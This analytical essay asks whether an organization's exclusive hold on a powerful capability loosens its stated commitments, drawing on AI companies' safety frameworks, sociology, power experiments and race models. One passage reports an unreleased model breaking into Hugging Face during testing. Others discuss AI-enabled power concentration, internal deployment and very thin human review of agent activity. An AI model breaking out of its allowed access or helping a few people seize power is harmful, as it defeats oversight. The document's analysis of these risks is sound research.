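# Does exclusive access to a powerful capability change an organization's stated values?

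## What counts as a shift, and how one could be traced to an exclusive capability

In 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement from several sentences to one. Willison (2026) compared the statement year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and noted that the short version no longer mentions safety. OpenAI was by then among the most advanced AI developers, but the two texts alone are not enough to tell whether its position had something to do with the change.

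The question is older than AI, since other organizations have held abilities that nobody else could match. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, codebreaking agencies have kept secret methods of reading other people's messages, and the Bell System carried most American telephone calls for much of the twentieth century. Such organizations usually make public promises too, and people have long disagreed about how the advantage affects them. Some think it weakens the promises, because nobody is left who can hold the organization to its word. Others think rivalry weakens promises and a comfortable lead makes them easier to keep. Sceptics of both views think that new wording mostly reflects new knowledge, or that the promises never bound anyone. Choosing between these answers requires some agreement on what counts as a change and what would show that the advantage caused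 it.

For AI companies, much of the evidence is in *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the company will then do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies that have published one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires before it releases a model with those abilities or, at the highest level, continues developing it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the measures that should follow. OpenAI's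 Charter, adopted in 2018, is instead a short statement of the principles by which the company means to pursue its mission.

### The terms

An *exclusive capability* is a strategically important ability that no rival can currently match. The *holder* is the firm, agency or state that has it. Since exclusivity depends on what rivals can do, it can end without any change in the holder. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) distinguish concentration between AI projects, where one company has a model that other companies lack, from concentration within a leading project, where a few people can use a model that their colleagues cannot. This section focuses on concentration between projects because stated values belong to whole organizations. Concentration within a project may also matter, since the few people who control a capability may not be the people who write the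 organization's promises.

A *lead* is a margin, often disputed, over the nearest rival. A company whose model tops a ranking by a few points, and whose rival catches up within a month, has a lead but not an exclusive capability. Anthropic's policy defines a lead much more strictly. The company counts as "in the lead" when it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Highly capable means, roughly, that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A lead in this sense is close to an exclusive capability. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to know.

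A *stated value* is an aim or principle that an organization publicly says it serves, a *commitment* is a stated promise to do or not do something specific, and *practice* is what the organization actually does, promised or not. OpenAI's Charter states the value that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and it makes a commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system first. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger for this commitment would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An organization can describe almost any conduct as serving a broad value, so it is hard to show that it has broken one. Outsiders can check conduct against a specific commitment, so most of the usable evidence about values comes from commitments.

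Commitments also differ in strength. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, Zhu (2026) counts a statement as a commitment at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu ranks plain description in the present tense ("we test every model") as strongest because it works as a standing promise in a policy document. A "may" commits a company to almost nothing, but it often replaces a "will" from the old version, and a narrower definition would miss the connection between the two.

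### Four kinds of shift

A clause in a company's policy might read, "We will pause if tests fail." Real clauses are longer, but many have this form. OpenAI, for example, commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest danger level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A *loosening* makes such a clause less binding, and a *tightening* makes it more binding. Loosening can happen in four ways.

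| Kind of shift | What becomes of the clause | What an outsider needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence disappears | The old and new documents |
| Weakening | "We may pause if tests fail" | The old and new documents, compared word by word |
| Reinterpretation | Same sentence, but "fail" now means failing every test, where it used to mean failing any one | The working definition of "fail", which may be internal |
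| Departure in practice | Same sentence, same meaning, and the company carries on after a failed test | The test results and a record of what the company did next |

Deletion is the easiest shift to spot, though a missing sentence may have moved. Zhu uses a separate category, relocation, for a promise that remains only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. If the imaginary company moved its clause to a page about what it hopes the whole industry will do, the clause would still be published but would no longer bind the company.

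Changing "will" to "may" is the most visible way to weaken a commitment, but there are others. Zhu lists six aspects of a commitment that can change how it binds: its scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, and what consequence follows. The imaginary company could keep the word "will" and still confine the clause to its largest models, require two failed tests, hand the decision from an independent board to the chief executive, or replace "pause" with "review". Some edits strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another, as in "we will pause for at least six months if tests fail twice". Zhu codes these mixed cases as weakenings, which keeps the coding consistent but biases the totals somewhat towards weakening.

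Reinterpretation is harder to establish because it looks so much like clarification. Suppose the company's staff always took "fail" to mean that a model crossed the danger line on any one test. Then a valuable model crosses the line on one test out of nine, and the managers conclude that a failure means crossing it on all of them. They may be bending the rule, or they may be facing for the first time a case that nobody had thought about when they wrote it. To tell which, one would want to know what people in the company took the word to mean before any decision depended on it.

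Some promises include conditions that make them stricter or looser depending on a company's position. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers guard them. Google reasons that if equally capable models are already on the market with few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A company level with its rivals can make that argument, but one far ahead of them mostly can't. The same promise is therefore stricter for a leader than for a follower, even though its wording and meaning haven't changed. The shift to look for is a company adding or removing a condition like this.

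Sociologists have two explanations for why practice departs from a clause that still stands, and Zhu draws on both. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described *decoupling*, a lasting gap between what an organization displays to outsiders and what it does. In the imaginary company, this would mean that the managers know a test failed and keep the clause for show. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described *structural secrecy*, in which no single part of a specialized organization sees how far the whole has strayed. The company would look the same from outside as it would under decoupling, but the testing team would have filed its result without the training team ever learning that it counts as a failure.

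Practice can also become stricter than the text, and comparing only the documents can miss that change. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. When Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December, the July version was still current.

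### Four tests

**Does the wording change after the capability arrives?** A capability cannot have caused a revision made before anyone expected the capability. But an organization that foresees an advantage next year may rewrite its promises this year, and Anthropic's definition of a lead already covers models that it will "imminently" develop. The revision should therefore be compared with the date when the leadership began to count on the capability, which outsiders usually learn late or never.

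A shift can loosen a commitment, as one would expect if advantage corrupts promises, or tighten it, as one would expect if a lead gives an organization room to be careful. Finding out which happened requires comparing the old and new texts, because the organization's own summary of the changes may omit some. A *silent change* is a material change to a commitment that this summary does not identify. The direction of a shift proves little by itself about whether an exclusive capability caused it. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced across AI companies weakened or removed a commitment, so one should expect a typical revision to loosen commitments whether or not the company holds anything exclusive.

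**Do organizations without the capability change in the same way?** Say the holder loosens six of its ten promises over two years, and a similar firm with no special advantage loosens five of its ten. At most one promise in ten is then left for the capability to explain. Economists call this reasoning difference-in-differences:

effect of the capability = (change in the holder) − (change in the comparison organization)

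Subtracting the other firm's change from the holder's works only if the two would otherwise have changed alike and the holder's advantage does not affect the other firm. The second condition is very hard for AI companies to meet. Google writes that some protective measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic makes several commitments depend on what its competitors do. If the leader loosens its promises and a follower does the same because the leader has pulled ahead, the two changes cancel in the subtraction, which hides a real effect.

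**Does the change reverse when the advantage ends?** If an organization returns to its old promise once rivals have caught up, the case that the capability caused the shift is much stronger. The American atomic monopoly is unusual in having a clear end, the first Soviet test in 1949. We learn less if the promise stays loose, since rules and habits often outlast the circumstances that produced them. The end of a monopoly also starts a rivalry, so whatever happens next has at least two possible causes.

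### Why the inference is hard

Suppose the imaginary company deletes its clause a year after building the best model. During that year it also took on large investors, tripled its staff, made its research secret and signed a defence contract. Any of these could account for the deletion. Investors want products on schedule, a rule that suited a small staff may not suit a larger one, secrecy makes a broken promise harder to notice, and a government customer may object to pauses. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, which means that the suspected cause occurs alongside other things that could produce the same result. Exclusive capabilities are especially prone to it because they attract money and official attention, and often need both to exist.

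The AI companies' own explanations show how hard it is to separate the causes of a shift. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the guaranteed readership of its full, unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the information was highly sensitive, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". The information plausibly becomes more sensitive as the models become more powerful, but a growing headcount would be a reason to tighten access even at a company with ordinary models. Anthropic's explanation doesn't indicate how much each reason contributed to the decision.

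A month later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) traced the decision to two events. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new capability and the embarrassing accident came close together, and either would have been reason enough for a rewrite.

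Law is another cause, but it is easier to account for. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. Such requirements apply to several large developers at once, so if holders and non-holders all revise their policies soon after a law takes effect, the law is the more likely explanation. Comparing the two groups helps account for causes they share, but it helps much less with the investors, growth and secrecy that come only to the holder.

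Few organizations have ever held a strategically important ability that nobody else could match, and those few, such as a wartime government, a telephone company and an AI developer, have little else in common. Because there are more candidate causes than cases, statistics cannot separate the causes. Researchers have to rely on a close reading of who decided what, when, and why.

That kind of reading needs internal records. Governments often keep files on weapons and codebreaking closed for decades, and companies may never open theirs. Historical cases therefore tend to offer better evidence of motive than recent ones. AI companies have published many dated texts but reveal little of the discussions behind them. The public texts also have gaps. Zhu found nine files that AI companies had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label. Anthropic had also withdrawn three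 earlier versions of a companion compliance document, so readers can see the document's list of changes but cannot check it against the originals.

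## The view that advantage loosens commitments

Most promises last because others can punish an organization that breaks them. Customers can leave, regulators can impose fines, employees can resign or talk to reporters, and a rival can point out that it kept its own word. People who think advantage loosens commitments argue that an exclusive capability weakens all of these checks at about the same time, until the holder's promises depend mostly on its own willingness to keep them. In the two classic sociological accounts, many leaders may well be sincere, but they change what their organization stands for while trying to make it work.

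### Michels on indispensable leaders

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German sociologist Robert Michels used the German Social Democratic Party as his case. It was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. He was active in it from 1902 to 1907 and knew its literature closely, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party stood for equality and elected its officials, but Michels argued that a small group of officials still ran it, and that this would happen in every organization, even an anarchist one.

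He began with small associations that their members controlled closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and their representative could not open wage talks without a written mandate signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts. Many early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation.

Michels thought that none of this could last as a party grew. Ten thousand people cannot meet to discuss daily business, so they delegate it. As the business gets more complicated, they pick delegates who understand law and can speak in public, and from 1906 a party school in Berlin trained such people. After some years in office, the delegates know things that ordinary members don't, so the party can no longer easily do without them. Michels called this indispensability the leader's principal source of power. In 1906, 24 of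 the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

The party's rules could stay the same while its members lost control of their leaders. The members formally supervised everything their leaders did, but they received only summary reports, and even party congresses passed important questions to committees that met in private. Michels wrote that the loss of control did not come from "any special change in the rules", so comparing the party's statutes year by year would not have revealed it. Where members did pass laws to restrain their leaders, he added, "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders".

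Michels also argued, according to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, that the party's small elite came to treat the organization as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. This is an early description of *mission drift*, an organization's movement away from its founding purpose.

Michels went too far in claiming to have found a law. Jacobin criticizes him but grants that professional officials at least tend to dominate large parties. The best-known exception is the American printers' union, which Lipset, Trow and Coleman described in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organized parties competed for office in the union, and members voted leaders out. Michels thought that education and a habit of asking "why?" could slow the process but not stop it.

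Michels's case also did not involve an exclusive capability, since the Social Democrats had nothing that other parties could not match. Their leaders had a competence that nobody else inside the party shared, so Michels supports the view only by analogy. The public would rely on the holder of an exclusive capability roughly as party members relied on their officials, because neither group can check the work or do it themselves.

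### Selznick on the price of support

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency with unusual powers. Congress set it up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertilizer and develop a poor region, and it grew into the largest electric utility in the United States. Its leaders promised "grassroots democracy", by which they meant working through the valley's own institutions instead of governing it from Washington.

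In farming, the TVA kept this promise by handing much of its programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mainly for better-off farmers. Selznick called this *co-optation*, in which an organization takes outsiders into its decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The arrangement won the TVA powerful local defenders and gave them a say in its policy. Selznick found that the TVA's agricultural staff then opposed other federal agencies that wanted to work in the valley, including one that served poor farmers. He also found that the TVA retreated from its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and that Black farmers and tenants got little from the programme.

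Through all this the TVA kept talking about grassroots democracy, but the phrase had come to mean cooperation with the established farm institutions.

Selznick's account fits this view imperfectly. The TVA compromised because it was politically exposed, with private power companies fighting it in the courts, and an agency that needed nobody's support would have had no reason to bargain. But exclusive capabilities are expensive, and a holder that is safe from its critics may still depend heavily on whoever supplies its money, electricity or permits. Selznick shows how such dependence can change an organization's values. Historians have also disputed how far a quiet bargain explains the TVA's course. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the agency's early years, emphasizes open conflicts within the New Deal and "ruthless domination".

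### How an advantage could loosen a promise

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, reduced the general idea to a short formula for a leader who can take more at other people's expense:

leader's benefit = L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

The leader starts with L, takes an amount x, and gains l from each unit taken. The norm n is the most that other people consider it acceptable to take. Each unit beyond n has a psychological cost c, which by assumption falls as the leader's power p grows. The leader always takes up to the norm, and goes past it only if l is greater than c. A leader who has kept to the norm for years can therefore break it with no change in character, once growing power lowers c below l.

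The formula is about individuals, but it helps sort out what an exclusive capability might do to an organization. Suppose the imaginary company from earlier, which promised to pause if tests fail, now has a new model with no equal.

Exclusive access to a powerful model immediately weakens a company's critics. When rivals have similar models, outside researchers can repeat the company's tests on one of those and dispute the result, and unhappy customers can buy elsewhere. Once the company has the only such model, researchers need its permission to test anything comparable, and customers who leave have to accept a worse product. Lost sales and bad publicity, as well as a bad conscience, discourage a company from breaking its commitments, and exclusive access removes much of that deterrent.

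New uses appear at the same time. A promise not to do something is easy to keep while nobody can do it. If the new model can do the work of the company's own researchers, a pause that would once have delayed a product would now also delay the research behind every later product. The company would then have much more to gain from breaking a promise to pause, even though the wording of that promise hasn't changed.

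Because the model is valuable, the company also restricts who may know about it. It may have legitimate reasons, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the readership of its full risk reports. But every restriction excludes some people who might have insisted that a failed test matters, and those who remain are often the most invested in the project. Michels's party committees had a similar effect, even though they had no technical secret to protect.

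Success then weakens the norm itself. The company was right about the technology when outsiders doubted it. Suppose it carries on after one failed test and nothing bad happens. Its managers may decide that the test was too strict and that their own judgement is safeguard enough. Michels noticed the same habit in party executives, who justified overruling local branches by claiming a wider grasp of the circumstances and a keener socialist feeling. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar psychological process, in which power corrupts people by making them feel entitled. The managers might be right about the test, but by this point few people are in a position to look for harm, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the managers think.

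### Experiments on people given power

Studies of real leaders can't easily show whether power corrupts, because people who were already selfish may be more likely to seek it. Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning power to students at a Swiss business school, with real money at stake.

Their first experiment had 478 participants, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about pay. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 so that the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some could also take 150 points, which reduced followers' pay by a total of 180. Among leaders with one follower and no extra option, the estimated probability of a choice that shrank the group's total was 39 percent. It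 was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the extra option and 78 percent with both.

The second experiment bears more directly on stated values because the researchers first asked the students what a responsible leader should do. About 97 percent chose the default or the more generous option, and everyone heard the result. The researchers then made 168 of the students leaders for fifteen rounds. They gave a random 72 two more followers after the fifth round and a much more lucrative selfish option after the tenth, while the other 96 continued with one follower. Over the last ten rounds, excluding the few leaders who had endorsed selfishness from the start, 19.4 percent of the leaders with more power never broke the standard they had endorsed, compared with 46.8 percent of those with little power.

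The gap of 27 percentage points is large, but authority over other people doesn't explain all of it. More than half of the low-power leaders also broke their own standard at least once. Among the high-power leaders, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20 to 25 percent when they gained followers, an increase just short of statistical significance. It then rose to 39 percent when they gained the new option, which tripled what they could take. Extra followers made a clearer difference in the first experiment, but in both experiments they also spread the same loss over three people. Each person lost only 20 points, which some leaders may have found easier to justify. The results fit the idea that leaders act differently because they have new options at least as well as the idea that authority over others corrupts them.

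In the research by Bendahan and colleagues, students who scored high for honesty on a personality test began less selfishly, but power affected them just as much as other students, contrary to what the researchers expected. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic (2012), however, had found that people with a weak moral identity, for whom being moral is less central to their sense of who they are, were more prone to serve themselves when they received power. Both findings can be true, since honesty as a personality trait and moral identity are different measures. Together they make it risky to assume that appointing decent people is enough to protect an organization's promises.

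The best-known experiments on power and stated standards are weaker evidence. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) tested whether power makes people stricter about other people's conduct and laxer about their own. In the first of five experiments, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had held power or been subject to it. Those who recalled holding power were somewhat stricter about other people padding their travel expenses. They also reported higher scores in a dice lottery that nobody could check, which suggests that they cheated more.

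Three further experiments, with 172 students in all, compared how people judged an offence when they imagined committing it themselves and when somebody else did. Students playing prime ministers rated their own speeding at 7.6 on a nine-point scale of acceptability and another person's at 6.3, while students playing civil servants rated the two about equally. Across the three experiments, whether the offence was their own or someone else's accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in powerful participants' ratings. In the fifth experiment, with 105 students, the double standard appeared only among people who thought they deserved their power. Those who thought they did not judged themselves more harshly than others. If that holds, the double standard is more likely in an organization that believes it has earned its lead, though the interaction behind this result was small.

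The second author, Diederik Stapel, later proved to have fabricated data extensively. Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reported that an inquiry by three universities had found fraud in 55 of his publications, and Retraction Watch's *Diederik Stapel retraction count updated to 57* (2015) tallied the retractions. The publisher's page for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* carried no retraction notice in May 2026. The result is still not solid, because the groups were small, several key comparisons sit close to the usual threshold of significance, and the printed statistics contain discrepancies. The main tests for the third and fourth experiments imply 72 and 74 participants, while the method section gives 88 and 42, though these may be misprints.

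Later replications have mostly gone against the ideas and methods behind the paper, without repeating its experiments as such:

- The comparison of one's own offences with other people's came from earlier work by Valdesolo and DeSteno. They had also reported in 2007 that people excuse members of their own group. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy*, tested that result on two samples of more than 600 Americans each, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as a failure.
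- Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky reasoned that powerful people focus on rewards and follow their self-interest. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a related experiment by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel with 295 people where the original had 113. As FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* records, they did not find the expected effect on this reward-seeking tendency, though they partly confirmed one on stereotyping.
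- Many Labs 3, a large joint replication project, found no evidence that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*.
- Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested a claim that feeling powerful improves motor skill. Across 603 people they found a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to nothing.

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Galinsky and two co-authors defended the method of asking people to recall a time when they had power, arguing that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Even if they are right, briefly recalling power is a poor substitute for running a company. The Swiss experiments deserve more weight because they gave people actual control over other people's money.

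### From students to organizations

The leaders in the Swiss experiments decided alone, anonymously and for their own financial gain. In a company or a ministry, a decision to break a promise usually passes through lawyers, a board and the staff who must carry it out. Any of them can object, and most gain little from the decision personally. Michels would answer that these people come to rely on the leaders for information, but the extent of that reliance varies between organizations, and the experiments cannot measure it.

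An exclusive capability may also leave most people in the organization no more powerful than before. A clerk in a codebreaking agency, for example, helps run a system that no rival can match but still needs permission to take a document home. If power has a psychological effect, it would probably appear among the few people who decide what the capability is used for.

The followers in the experiments could neither leave nor answer back, and in this respect the experiments fit holders better than ordinary firms. Most companies deal with people who can do both, but a holder's customers, critics and regulators may have little choice, which would put them in a position more like that of the students who waited to learn what they would be paid.

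The leaders in the experiments could break the standard they had endorsed but could not amend it, whereas organizations can amend their written policies. The research therefore gives some reason to expect that organizations with an advantage will depart from their promises in practice, but much less reason to expect any particular change in wording.

### AI models kept inside the company

In 2025 several researchers argued that AI could combine all of these mechanisms. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) considered *internal deployment*, in which a developer makes an AI system available only within its own organization. They expected the most capable systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. A company could use such systems for AI research, its scarcest and most valuable kind of labour. The leading company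 would then extend its lead and have less reason to show or sell its best system to anyone.

A few employees would have access to abilities that nobody outside the company could examine, possibly with fewer safeguards than a public product has. Stix and colleagues warned that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing, and that it might eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that people who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could remove that need by doing the work. The party officials Michels described, by contrast, still depended on their members' dues.

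Stix and colleagues conceded that, when they wrote, there was no public evidence either way on how carefully companies treated their internal systems. By late 2026 there was some evidence in the companies' own disclosures, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and AI led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimated that people review about 0.0001 percent or less of all activity. For OpenAI's coding agents, they estimated that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the records went forward for review.

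These figures show that human review became very thin, but not that anyone loosened a promise. No staff could read tens of millions of records a week, so volume may be the cause, and secrecy may have little to do with it. Senior people still made the decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to release a model. The companies' voluntary disclosure of the figures is more telling for this view, because each company used its own measures and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. The companies also expect that an early advantage could grow into a durable lead once models help to build their successors, in which case the outside checks would not return on their own.

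### What the view predicts

If this view is right, commitments should loosen after the organization gains the capability, or after its leaders begin to count on it. The first clauses to weaken should be those that block a newly possible use, while promises about unrelated matters should stay the same. The process may be slow, since Michels described changes that took years, so finding the commitments unchanged at one early date would do little to refute the view. It would still count heavily against the view if a promise held, in text and in practice, through years when the organization had much to gain by breaking it.

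An organization with exclusive access to a powerful capability should loosen its commitments, but much of that change may not appear in writing. Michels, Selznick and the Swiss experiments all suggest that conduct drifts away from commitments whose wording stays the same, so counting revised clauses will probably understate the effect. The organization might even demand more of others while demanding less of itself, though this prediction is shaky because it relies on the hypocrisy experiments.

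If this view is right, the holder should loosen its commitments more than similar organizations that lack the capability. If those organizations loosen theirs just as much, growth, law or fashion would explain the change equally well. If they loosen theirs more, that would count heavily against the view, because it is roughly what one would expect if rivalry were the cause.

On this view, whether weakened promises recover after an organization loses its advantage depends on why they weakened. If outsiders had lost their leverage, the promises should recover once rivals catch up and customers and critics have alternatives. If leaders had become indispensable and review had become private, the promises may well stay weak, since people used to deciding alone seldom give up that power. An organization that restored its old promise soon after losing its lead would support the explanation from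 lost leverage, while one that kept the looser promise would fit Michels but also most of the competing explanations.

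## The view that rivalry loosens commitments and a lead protects them

Suppose that keeping its promise to pause after a failed test would delay the imaginary company by three months. If its nearest rival is two years behind, the company loses some revenue but stays in front. If the rival is three weeks behind, the company loses first place, and perhaps some customers and researchers too. On the view that advantage corrupts, rivals help to keep an organization honest. The opposite view is that rivals are the main reason an organization breaks promises that would set it back, and that one with a secure lead has the most room to be careful.

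### The collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is the clearest modern statement of this view. The company had previously promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it stopped promising the most demanding safeguards unilaterally and instead recommended them to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Google had also cited global competition when it rewrote its AI principles in 2025.

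The expense of pausing alone would be reason enough for a purely selfish company to continue. Anthropic added that a lone pause might not help the public either, because the total danger depends on what every developer does. Economists call this a collective action problem, because every developer might prefer that they all pause, yet each thinks it better to continue if the rest continue.

The argument works only for a company that is more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every company can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they all carry on. The argument also assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real but think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted others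 to act. Anthropic had reason to be less hopeful. When it released the new policy, it explained that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so its revision is evidence of how a company plans for rivalry, and much weaker evidence that a rival forced the change. In May 2025 it had introduced stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and it judged the burden reasonable. The view must therefore be about very burdensome promises, some of which would be hard to keep with any lead. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by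 the most capable state hackers.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety a lead buys. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins:

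score = c − s

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on ∆, the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The best team wins, and its safety level is

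s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1

This follows from the runner-up's choices. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, which then becomes its chance of success. If it holds back, it gets 1 − e when the leader succeeds, which happens with probability s, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s − ∆ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ ∆/e. The leader gains nothing by cutting its safety below ∆/e, since it would win anyway and would only add to the risk.

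With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken, and the risk falls to 20 percent.

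| Gap between the top two (∆) | Leader's safety level at e = 0.5 | Leader's safety level at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they bring the top two closer together on average. With e and µ both at 1, the average risk is two in three with two teams and five in six with five teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, which would alarm people who fear concentrated power.

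A lead also has to be visible to have this effect. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team, including the leader, chooses the same safety level. The race as a whole is safer in this case, with a risk of one in two for two teams at the same settings, because no team can discover that a rival is close behind.

The model includes safety precautions but leaves out promises. Precautions only slow a team down, so a team without rivals always chooses complete safety. The model also leaves out impatient investors and managers who have stopped listening to critics, and it assumes that a team sure of winning gains nothing from carelessness. The protective effect of a large lead therefore follows partly from the assumptions. The more informative result is that a team only just ahead takes hardly any precautions. AI companies that overtake one another every few weeks are much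 closer to that case than to a secure lead.

### Slack

A lead can also protect promises by giving an organization money and time to spare. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and suppliers, who will leave if they get too little. They called the surplus *organizational slack*:

slack = resources available − payments needed to keep everyone in the coalition

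Nobody in the company knows exactly how little each group would accept, so some of the surplus goes on higher wages or lower prices than necessary, or on departments that grow without much scrutiny. This slack builds up in good years, and the company draws on it in bad ones.

Slack also lets a company pursue conflicting goals. A safety team that wants another month of testing can coexist with a sales team that wants the product tomorrow, as long as the company can absorb the delay. When a rival takes a third of its customers, the managers have to choose between the two teams, and they may cut the testing without deciding that safety matters less.

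But slack only makes restraint possible. Managers can spend it on testing, a new headquarters or buying competitors, and the theory doesn't imply that they will choose testing. A technical lead doesn't guarantee slack either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but also described it as scraping together two profitable quarters in a row while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may have the best model and still feel unable to afford a delay.

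### The race to the top

Rivalry may also strengthen promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its good practices because these attract staff and customers. When people tell him they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

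Amodei thinks leading by example works best for the company in front, which can push the others harder to improve, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards more powerful AI. Since Amodei grants that a company can lead by example from second place, Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade-off, especially as he finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

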